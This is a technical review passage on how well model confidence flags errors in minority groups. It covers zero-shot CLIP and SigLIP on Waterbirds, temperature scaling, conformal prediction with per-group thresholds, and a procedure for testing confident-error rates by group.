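### Zero-shot CLIP and SigLIP on each Waterbirds group

No study appears to have published the mean confidence of errors, error-detection AUROC or h by group for CLIP, SigLIP or DINO models of several sizes. Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 models but measured only accuracy.

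The closest evidence comes from Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*. They tested three zero-shot models on Waterbirds: a ViT-B/32 from OpenAI, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B and a SigLIP ViT-B/16. Their main confidence score was the difference between the two highest logits. With two classes, this ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does. They chose thresholds that accepted 90%, 80% and 70% of the validation images, then applied them to the test images.

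The researchers also compared two kinds of prompts. The plain prompts were "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The species prompts named each of the dataset's 200 bird species, and the researchers combined the species scores into one score for each class. The table gives error rates among the accepted predictions.

| Prompts | Model | Worst group, at 90% / 80% / 70% coverage | All images, at 90% / 80% / 70% coverage |
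|---|---|---|---|
| Species | OpenAI CLIP | 30.6% / 28.1% / 24.0% | 12.6% / 9.8% / 6.9% |
| Species | LAION CLIP | 30.0% / 25.7% / 21.4% | 10.0% / 7.3% / 5.0% |
| Species | SigLIP | 6.7% / 5.3% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 1.5% / 0.7% |
| Plain | OpenAI CLIP | 57.2% / 58.9% / 60.8% | 27.9% / 26.0% / 24.6% |
| Plain | LAION CLIP | 73.0% / 76.7% / 78.6% | 37.2% / 36.2% / 34.7% |
| Plain | SigLIP | 51.2% / 52.3% / 52.7% | 14.6% / 12.2% / 10.3% |

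With plain prompts, abstaining lowers the overall error rate but raises the worst group's, although SigLIP's rise could be chance. With species prompts, both error rates fall. This fits the theorem on symmetric margins, because the worst-group error rate is above 50% in all three rows with plain prompts and below 50% in all three with species prompts. Prompt wording can therefore determine whether confidence helps or harms the worst group for the same model.

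The overall figures are enough to calculate h for all groups together. With species prompts, OpenAI's CLIP misclassifies 15.5% of the test images. At the 80% setting, it accepts 80.3% of the images and gets 9.8% of those wrong, so its accepted errors are 7.9% of all images, or about half of its errors. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Species prompts: e | h | k | Plain prompts: e | h | k |
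|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 16% | 51% | 86% | 29% | 68% | 81% |
| LAION CLIP | 13% | 45% | 88% | 38% | 74% | 82% |
| SigLIP | 6% | 19% | 84% | 19% | 51% | 84% |

Among these six classifiers, those with fewer errors generally have a lower h. But the models differ in training data and training method, and no row isolates the effect of scale. The threshold also differs from row to row because it is set by coverage rather than fixed at a confidence such as 90%.

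For OpenAI's CLIP with species prompts, Sahoo and colleagues report that 28.1% of the accepted predictions in the worst group were wrong, compared with 22.7% under the group-agnostic reference. These error rates imply a k/h ratio of about 1.3 in the worst group, compared with 1.7 over all images. Confidence still helps separate errors from correct predictions in that group, but less than the overall ratio suggests. The worst group did significantly worse than the reference in five of the six rows.

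Confidence was better at identifying errors on NICO++, a set of photographs showing 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, rock and water. For OpenAI's CLIP, lowering the coverage target from 90% to 70% reduced the error rate in the worst context from 18.0% to 6.6%. Each context is a group containing many classes and, unlike the backgrounds in Waterbirds, is not tied to one label.

### How the background affects confidence

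Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the background itself changes confidence. They pasted each test bird onto several land and water scenes, keeping its size and position the same, to make 23,176 images. They then compared the effect of switching between land and water with that of a control, switching between two scenes of the same type. With species prompts, changing the type moved the logit difference 1.67 times as much as the control did for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times as much for LAION's and 1.39 times as much for SigLIP. The control also had a large effect, so the details of a scene matter as well as whether it shows land or water.

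The effect also appears among correct predictions. A correctly classified bird on its usual background has higher confidence than one on the misleading background in 67% to 72% of pairs. The background thus lowers k in the minority groups. A system that refers low-confidence images to a person will refer a larger share of the correctly recognized gulls in forests than of the correctly recognized gulls at sea.

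Using the highest logit as the confidence score reduced this imbalance, but it flagged errors less well overall. This score measures how closely the image matches its best prompt, regardless of the runner-up. With species prompts at the 80% setting, it shrank the gap between overall coverage and the least-covered group's coverage from 13–22 points to 4–6. But the error rate among accepted predictions rose by about 2 points, and the worst group's error rate did not clearly change. On NICO++, the same score raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points.

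### A larger CLIP model on the same test

Sahoo and colleagues repeated the test with two larger CLIP models, both ViT-L/14. For these, they published overall accuracy and the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus that of the least-covered group. The gaps below are in percentage points at the 80% setting.

| Training data and prompts | ViT-B/32: accuracy | ViT-B/32: coverage gap | ViT-L/14: accuracy | ViT-L/14: coverage gap |
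|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, species | 84.5% | 13.3 | 95.0% | 31.8 |
| LAION-2B, species | 86.7% | 22.0 | 93.4% | 9.1 |
| OpenAI, plain | 70.6% | 9.2 | 83.9% | 26.8 |
| LAION-2B, plain | 61.6% | 4.9 | 74.2% | 13.8 |

The larger models are more accurate in every row, but the coverage gap grows in three rows and shrinks in the fourth. A large gap can occur even when confidence flags errors well. With OpenAI's larger model and species prompts, the system accepts roughly half of the images in the least-covered group. Suppose the model has a 10% error rate there and the system accepts 48% of the images. It might keep 50% of the correct predictions and 30% of the errors, or 43% of the correct predictions and 93% of the errors. Coverage is the same in both cases, but abstaining removes 70% of the errors in the first and only 7% in the second.

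The researchers could resolve this by splitting each group's accepted images into correct and wrong predictions. They already have the labels, predictions and scores, so they would not need to run the models again.

### Error detection on datasets without known groups

Studies that don't separate results by group do compare CLIP and SigLIP models of different sizes. They usually report the AUROC for telling correct predictions from errors and a false-positive rate called FPR95. FPR95 is the share of errors that pass a threshold chosen to keep 95% of correct predictions, which is h when k is 95%.

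Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, measured how well ordinary softmax confidence detects errors:

| Model | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: h when k is 95% | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: h when k is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.899 | 52.1% | 0.808 | 71.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.909 | 47.3% | 0.810 | 73.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.936 | 31.5% | 0.829 | 68.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.928 | 46.1% | 0.842 | 65.8% |
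| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 0.956 | 29.1% | 0.868 | 64.1% |

In both families, the largest model's confidence best separates errors from correct predictions. The improvement is substantial on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a confidence threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions still lets through about two-thirds of the largest models' errors.

FPR95 can fall even as a larger share of errors passes a fixed threshold. In the Bayes illustration with balanced groups, improving the features from d = 2 to d = 4 reduces h from 77% to 25% when the threshold is set to keep 95% of correct predictions. At a fixed threshold of 90% confidence, h rises from 11% to 24%. Better features make correct predictions more confident, so the threshold that keeps 95% of them moves from 58% confidence to almost 90%. An operator who resets the threshold for each new model would find confidence more useful, but one who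 always uses 90% would see a larger share of errors pass.

Lafon and colleagues also found that confidence detects errors poorly on datasets where CLIP has low accuracy. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the ViT-B/32 classified 35.8% of images correctly, and its confidence detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.64. If the same relationship holds between groups, errors will be harder to detect in the groups where they are most common. But EuroSAT differs from the other datasets in more than accuracy, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a test within one dataset.

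Dong and colleagues tested how well CLIP's confidence detects its errors on Waterbirds. The AUROC was 0.77, and a threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions also kept 84% of the errors. On ten ordinary datasets, CLIP ViT-B/16 had an average AUROC of 0.82, and thresholds set the same way kept an average of 70% of the errors. The Waterbirds result combines all four groups, so it does not give the AUROC within any of them.

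To improve detection, Dong and colleagues add a second score, which measures how similar the new image's embedding is to the average embedding of a few labelled examples of the predicted class. When they took the Waterbirds examples from the balanced test set and evaluated on the remaining images, h at 95% k fell from 84% to 77%. The improvement was smaller with examples from the training set, which they attribute to the spurious correlation in the training images. Nearly all landbirds in those images are on land, so a gull in a forest probably resembles the average "landbird" image closely enough to seem correctly classified.

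A more accurate classifier can make errors that are harder to flag. When Dong and colleagues also used the averaged images to help choose the class, average accuracy on the ten datasets rose from 64% to 76%, but h at 95% k rose from 54% to 59%. They suggest this happened because the few remaining errors resembled the difficult images that the model classified correctly.

Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, go further and model how the embeddings of each class are spread around their average. On ordinary ImageNet images, this reduced h at 95% k from 71% to 55% for CLIP ViT-B/32. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, using a ViT-B/16, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.69 for this method and 0.64 for Dong and colleagues' method. Both methods had learned what each class normally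 looks like from ordinary ImageNet images. A detector that does well on typical images may therefore fail on unusual ones, which is a particular concern for minority groups.

*From What to How* identifies more than 220 cases in which CLIP gives a class a high score for images that do not belong to it. Some involve spurious visual features, while others come from ambiguous class names, such as "crane", or from writing in the picture. CLIP was less vulnerable to the spurious features than ordinary linear classifiers were. Larger CLIP models did better on the paper's test, but this does not show what happens to h, because the test scores one class at a time and does not give the model's confidence in the class it finally predicts.

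### Calibration measured on subgroups of CelebA

Futami and Ishida (2026) measured calibration on subgroups of CelebA in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, using a Vision Transformer and, in a separate experiment, a ResNet. They report the multicalibration error, the largest violation of the multicalibration condition over all combinations of subgroup and confidence bin.

Multicalibration error weights each gap by the subgroup's share of the data, so a small subgroup hardly affects it. Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 CelebA test images. If they are one of the subgroups, they cannot raise it above 0.009, even if the model gives 100% confidence to the wrong answer for every one of them.

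Futami and Ishida found that temperature scaling was less reliable than other corrections in some of their CelebA tests, and they suggest that a single temperature may not be enough to correct errors in subgroups. This is evidence that calibration can differ between subgroups of a real dataset. But h can't be inferred from a subgroup's calibration error, which can come from too much or too little confidence, and from correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

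### Shortcuts and confidence in language models

Language models show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested chat models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA2-Chat and Mistral-7B on the same kind of task as MultiNLI. In some test sets, a superficial feature, such as many shared words or a negation, pointed to the wrong answer. The models' average confidence rarely fell below 60% and was often well above their accuracy, and this gap was larger on the sets with shortcuts than on the standard set.

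The paper interprets this as the models being more confident in the shortcuts, but the gap can also widen if they make more errors at the same confidence. If a model always has 85% confidence, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 45% widens the gap from 15 to 40 points without any prediction becoming more confident. The result does show that these models did not lower their confidence enough when the shortcuts misled them. The chat models in this test are several generations old, and their confidence may be weak evidence of how confident current models are.

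## Correcting confidence and checking the correction group by group

When a confidence threshold misses too many errors in a minority group, temperature scaling is the obvious thing to try. It is cheap, and it gave zero-shot CLIP good average calibration. But in a two-class task it cannot change which errors the system catches at a given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits, divided by the temperature. The prediction with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. Here are three predictions before and after a temperature of 2:

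| Image | Prediction | Confidence | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | Landbird (wrong) | 95% | 81% |
| Landbird on land | Landbird (right) | 90% | 75% |
| Waterbird on water | Waterbird (right) | 70% | 60% |

A system that accepts the two most confident predictions out of the three accepts the misclassified waterbird at either temperature. With a fixed threshold of 90%, the system rejects both the misclassified waterbird and the correctly classified landbird at the higher temperature. A separate temperature for each background would not help with these two images, because both are "landbird" predictions on land and would stay in the same order of confidence.

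With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of predictions by confidence. Suppose one prediction's logit is 2 and 10 above those of the other two classes, and another prediction's logit is 2.8 above both. Their confidences are 88% and 89%. At T = 2 they become 73% and 67%, so the order flips. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses this by choosing the temperature that best separates errors from correct predictions, instead of the one that calibrates best. Rabanser and Papernot find that rescaling rarely changes the order much in practice. In their experiments, only corrections that also use the model's features improved the order meaningfully.

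### A temperature depends on the images used to fit it

The earlier background-only classifier shows that the best temperature depends on the group mix of the data used to fit it. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the Waterbirds training mix, so the best temperature there is 1, which leaves its confidence unchanged. On the balanced test set, the best temperature is about 7.4, which lowers its confidence from 98% to 64% on land and from 85% to 56% on water. Even after this correction, a 60% confidence threshold accepts every misclassified waterbird on land and rejects every correctly classified waterbird on water.

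Temperature scaling can also fail on ordinary validation data. In one of Futami and Ishida's CelebA experiments, with a ResNet, it raised average ECE from 0.010 to 0.015. That rise is no larger than the variation between their five training runs, so it may be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

Using two temperatures does not solve the problem if confidence alone decides which one applies. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes such a method, selective scaling, for classifying pixels. A small network uses the model's probability to estimate whether each prediction is right. Predictions classified as wrong usually get a temperature above 1, and the others get 1 or less. But a gull wrongly labeled "landbird" at 95% gets the same temperature as a woodpecker correctly labeled "landbird" at 95%, because the network receives the same input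 for both.

A calibrator that sees the image features could treat groups differently. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) argues that a calibrator that outputs the true probability given its inputs is also calibrated on every group that those inputs identify. The paper warns that a real calibrator may fall short of this because of limited data, lost information or a change in the images. Like the multicalibration theorem, the argument applies to "images on land" but not to "waterbirds on land", because the second group is defined by the true class.

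### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes, chosen so that the set contains the true one at a set rate, such as 90%. The usual version works as follows:

1. Take n labelled images that the model did not train on, and give each a score that is high when the model does badly. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability of the true class.
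2. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 images, this is the 90th smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new image, include every class whose score would be at most q.

If the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average. Researchers call this rate coverage, but they also use that word for the share of images that a selective classifier accepts, so the rate is called label coverage below.

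If the set for the gull in the forest contains both "landbird" and "waterbird", the operator knows to ask a person. If it contains only "landbird", the model has made a confident error. With two classes, the simplest score and no empty sets, the share of a group's images whose set omits the true class equals the group's confident-error rate, e × h, at a confidence threshold of q. The 90% guarantee therefore limits confident errors to 10% over all images, but it sets no limit for any one group.

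*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes versions with a separate threshold for each group or class. A new image's class is unknown, so the class version checks each candidate class against its own threshold. Each threshold needs enough images. For 90% label coverage, a group needs at least nine, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list and every set for that group must include every class.

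### Separate thresholds for each group on Waterbirds and CelebA

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared separate thresholds with better training. They trained classifiers on frozen features from four networks: a ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-B/32, DINOv2 and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels. The five training methods included an ordinary linear probe and the balanced last-layer retraining described earlier. They calibrated each classifier with three rules on images whose attribute matched the label 95% of the time, then tested it at six match rates from 95% down to 50%.

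The table gives label coverage in the worst group for the ordinary probe, with a target of 90%. The last two columns give the percentage-point difference between the best and worst training methods. The study's main results use adaptive prediction sets, which add up class probabilities instead of using the simplest score.

| Dataset and features | One shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Range over training methods, shared | Range over training methods, separate |
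|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56% | 87% | 29 | 1 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 51% | 85% | 36 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 82% | 88% | 5 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 65% | 87% | 22 | 1 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82% | 88% | 7 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82% | 89% | 6 | 0.3 |

With CLIP features and one shared threshold, the sets contained the true class for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the images, so it barely lowered the overall figure from the 90% reached on the rest.

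Separate thresholds raise label coverage without correcting any predictions. For a land image, the rule tests "waterbird" against the threshold for waterbirds on land. This threshold is lenient because the model often gives "waterbird" a low probability for these birds, so the label may enter the set at a probability of only a few percent. The effect is like using a stricter confidence threshold for "landbird" predictions on land, which sends more gulls in forests to a person, but also more woodpeckers. With CLIP features and the ordinary probe, the average set grew from 0.98 to 1.21 classes, and from 1.08 to 1.28 in the worst group.

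The paper's title overstates the case for this particular model. On CLIP features, balanced retraining with one shared threshold reached 85% label coverage in the worst group, the same as the ordinary probe with separate thresholds. Retraining also corrects errors, and it does not require the background of each new image. The methods need the following information:

| Method | Labelled images | New images |
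|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | Class | Nothing more |
| Separate thresholds | Class and background | Background |
| Separate thresholds with predicted backgrounds | Class, plus backgrounds for training the predictor | Nothing more |
| Balanced retraining, shared threshold | Class and background | Nothing more |
| Shift-robust threshold, the study's third rule | Class | True class, so nobody can use it in practice |

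Predicted backgrounds usually work nearly as well as true ones. Worst-group label coverage differed by at most 2 points between the two in 30 of 34 combinations of data, features and training method. The largest exception was the ordinary probe on CLIP's Waterbirds features, where the difference was 5 points even though the background predictor had an AUROC of 0.976.

None of the worst groups in the table quite reaches 90%. Octadion and colleagues had decided in advance that the worst group should come within 2 points of that for every training method, but only one of eight settings met this criterion. Most of the shortfall comes from small samples. The threshold for each Waterbirds minority group was set using 66 images, and the lowest of four noisy figures will usually fall below their average. In a simulation with the same sample sizes, a perfectly valid method averaged 87.0% in its worst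 group, close to the real Waterbirds average of 86.6%.

Changing the match rate hardly affected worst-group label coverage under either rule. This is expected, because the resampling changed how many images each group had but not what the images looked like. Coverage could still fall if the images showed a new kind of forest.

The CelebA rows provide little evidence about minority groups. To make the attribute match the label 95% of the time, the researchers reversed the dataset's usual association, so blond men became 47.5% of the calibration images. Those 7,095 images are repeated draws from only 140 photographs.

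### Classes that conformal sets miss

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP with thresholds calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, average label coverage was about 86%, not far below the 90% target, but the worst class had almost no coverage. Coverage was below 70% in 10–12% of classes, which would almost never happen by chance with 50 images per class.

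None of the repairs that work without labelled drawings helped the worst class:

| Method, with CLIP ViT-B/16 | Average label coverage | Worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| Separate thresholds, from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Conf-OT, using unlabelled drawings | 90% | 0% | 28 |
| Separate thresholds, from labelled drawings | 91% | 75% | 39 |

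Conf-OT, from *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025), adjusts the scores of the new images to bring them closer to those of the calibration images. It brought average coverage back to the target, so an operator who checked only the average would conclude that it had worked. Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% increased the worst class's coverage to just 31%, with an average prediction set of 453 classes. Using labelled drawings also requires a lot of labelling, and 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, raised the worst class's coverage to only about 53%.

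Operators could not have identified the weak classes from photographs. A class's label coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with its accuracy on drawings, but less than 0.2 with every measure taken on photographs. Checking the usual images therefore cannot replace labelled examples of the unusual ones. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled sample of the new images more efficiently. They train a second model on it to recognize where the classifier is likely to fail, and report better label coverage on difficult images than earlier methods.

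Larger models had higher accuracy on drawings, but about as many badly covered classes:

| Smallest and largest model tested | Accuracy | Classes with label coverage below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 at higher resolution | 48% and 61% | 12% and 11% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 | 56% and 67% | 12% and 13% |
| SigLIP, base and so400m | 66% and 73% | 10% and 11% |

This result shows that higher accuracy can leave the number of badly covered classes unchanged, but it does not measure h. The groups are whole classes, with no known spurious attribute. Each model also has its own threshold, and the larger CLIP model reached the same label coverage with sets of 15 classes instead of 27. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, average label coverage rose with model size in all three families.

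### Density-Aware Translation

Some methods change the model's scores in order to correct its predictions. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* corrects zero-shot CLIP by checking whether an image resembles real examples of a group, as well as the group's text prompt. On Waterbirds it works like this:

1. Choose 56 reference images from each group, so that their average embedding is close to the group's average.
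2. For a new image, compute the cosine similarity s to each group's prompt, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and to each plain class prompt.
3. Find the image's ten nearest reference images in each group. Divide the image's distance to the tenth by the same distance for each of those neighbors, and average the ten ratios. The result, D, is near 1 if the image lies among the group's examples and higher if it lies outside them.
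4. Replace each group similarity with s / (D + ε)^λ, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and λ is 10 on Waterbirds.
5. For each class, average the corrected group similarities and the plain class similarity. Predict the class with the highest score among these averages and the corrected group similarities.

Suppose the gull in the forest has a similarity of 0.25 to the prompt for landbirds on land and 0.24 to the prompt for waterbirds on land. If D is 1.05 for the landbirds and 1.00 for the waterbirds, the corrected similarities are 0.15 and 0.24, so "waterbird" now has the higher similarity. With λ = 10, a 5% difference in D cuts a similarity by 39%.

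The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the "inferred" column, CLIP itself guesses the backgrounds of the reference images from text prompts.

| CLIP model | Waterbirds: zero-shot | Waterbirds: corrected | Waterbirds: corrected, inferred | CelebA: zero-shot | CelebA: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 75.1% | 63.7% | 69.7% | 80.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 75.1% | 64.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
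| ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 83.3% | 79.8% | 73.4% | 84.9% |

The gains on Waterbirds are large, and average accuracy rose as well. The gains persisted when 15% of the reference images were in the wrong group, with the ViT-L/14 still reaching 83.7%. But anyone who has labelled reference images could use them to retrain a linear classifier instead. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a ViT-L/14 with balanced retraining had an error rate of only 10% in the worst group.

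The explanation for the gains is less convincing than the gains. The paper's plots show that images of waterbirds on land tend to have a higher D for their own group than for landbirds on water, so between those two groups, the correction would wrongly favor landbirds on water.

The paper does not measure confidence on errors. It reports worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and the gap between them, but not ECE, AUROC or h. It shows that the correction widens the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, and calls the predictions "more confident and reliable". The wider difference supports the claim that they are more confident, but not that they are more reliable, because it covers all images, including those the model still gets wrong.

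The correction could easily raise h. In the gull example, with CLIP's usual scale of 100, the original difference of 0.01 gives a confidence of 73%, and the corrected difference of about 0.09 gives more than 99.9%. When D favors the wrong group, the wrong answer would get the same near-certain confidence. Anyone who uses the corrected scores as confidences has to fit a new temperature and then measure h in every group.

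### An ordered test for one model

The following procedure applies to a zero-shot model, a linear probe or a fine-tuned model.

1. List the groups, using every spurious attribute that seems plausible for the task. Choose the confidence threshold and the highest confident-error rate that is acceptable in any group.
2. Split the labelled images of each group at random into a correction half and a test half. Put the test half aside.
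3. On the correction half, compute e, h and k for each group, and look at the confident errors for wrong labels.
4. Choose a correction. If k is well above h in every group, confidence separates errors from correct predictions, and a new temperature or threshold may be enough. Fit it on a mix of groups like the one expected in use, and check each group separately. If k is close to h or below it in some group, rescaling will not help. Retrain the last layer on balanced groups or, for a zero-shot model, try prompts that describe the classes more precisely. Separate thresholds are an option if the attribute is known for new images and people have time for the extra reviews.
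5. Freeze the corrected model and compute e, h and k on the test half. Compare it with the original model at the same threshold and also at the same coverage. If h and k have fallen by the same factor, the correction has only made the system accept fewer images.
6. If the confident-error rate in any group might still exceed the limit, do not let confidence decide which of those predictions to accept.

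In an invented example, the test half has 321 waterbirds on land, and the limit on the confident-error rate is 5%. The original model makes 128 errors, 90 of them confident. After balanced retraining, it makes 39 errors, 12 of them confident. The error rate e falls from 40% to 12%, the share of errors that are confident, h, falls from 70% to 31%, and the confident-error rate falls from 28% to 3.7%. But the 95% interval for the new confident-error rate runs from 2.2% to 6.4%, so the model has not yet passed. At the same rate, the tester would need about 1,150 images to rule out 5%.

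A small group may have too few images to show that a model meets a strict limit. If a model made no confident errors on CelebA's 180 test images of blond men, the upper end of the interval for its confident-error rate would still be 2.1%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 380 images without a confident error.

If h stays high, the operator cannot send only the minority group to a person, because the system cannot identify which images belong to it. A misclassified waterbird on land gets the same label as a landbird on land, and 73% of the Waterbirds training images are landbirds on land. A person would have to review every "landbird" prediction on land, whatever its confidence. If that is too much work, the operator needs a different model, or more labelled images of the minority group to retrain this one.
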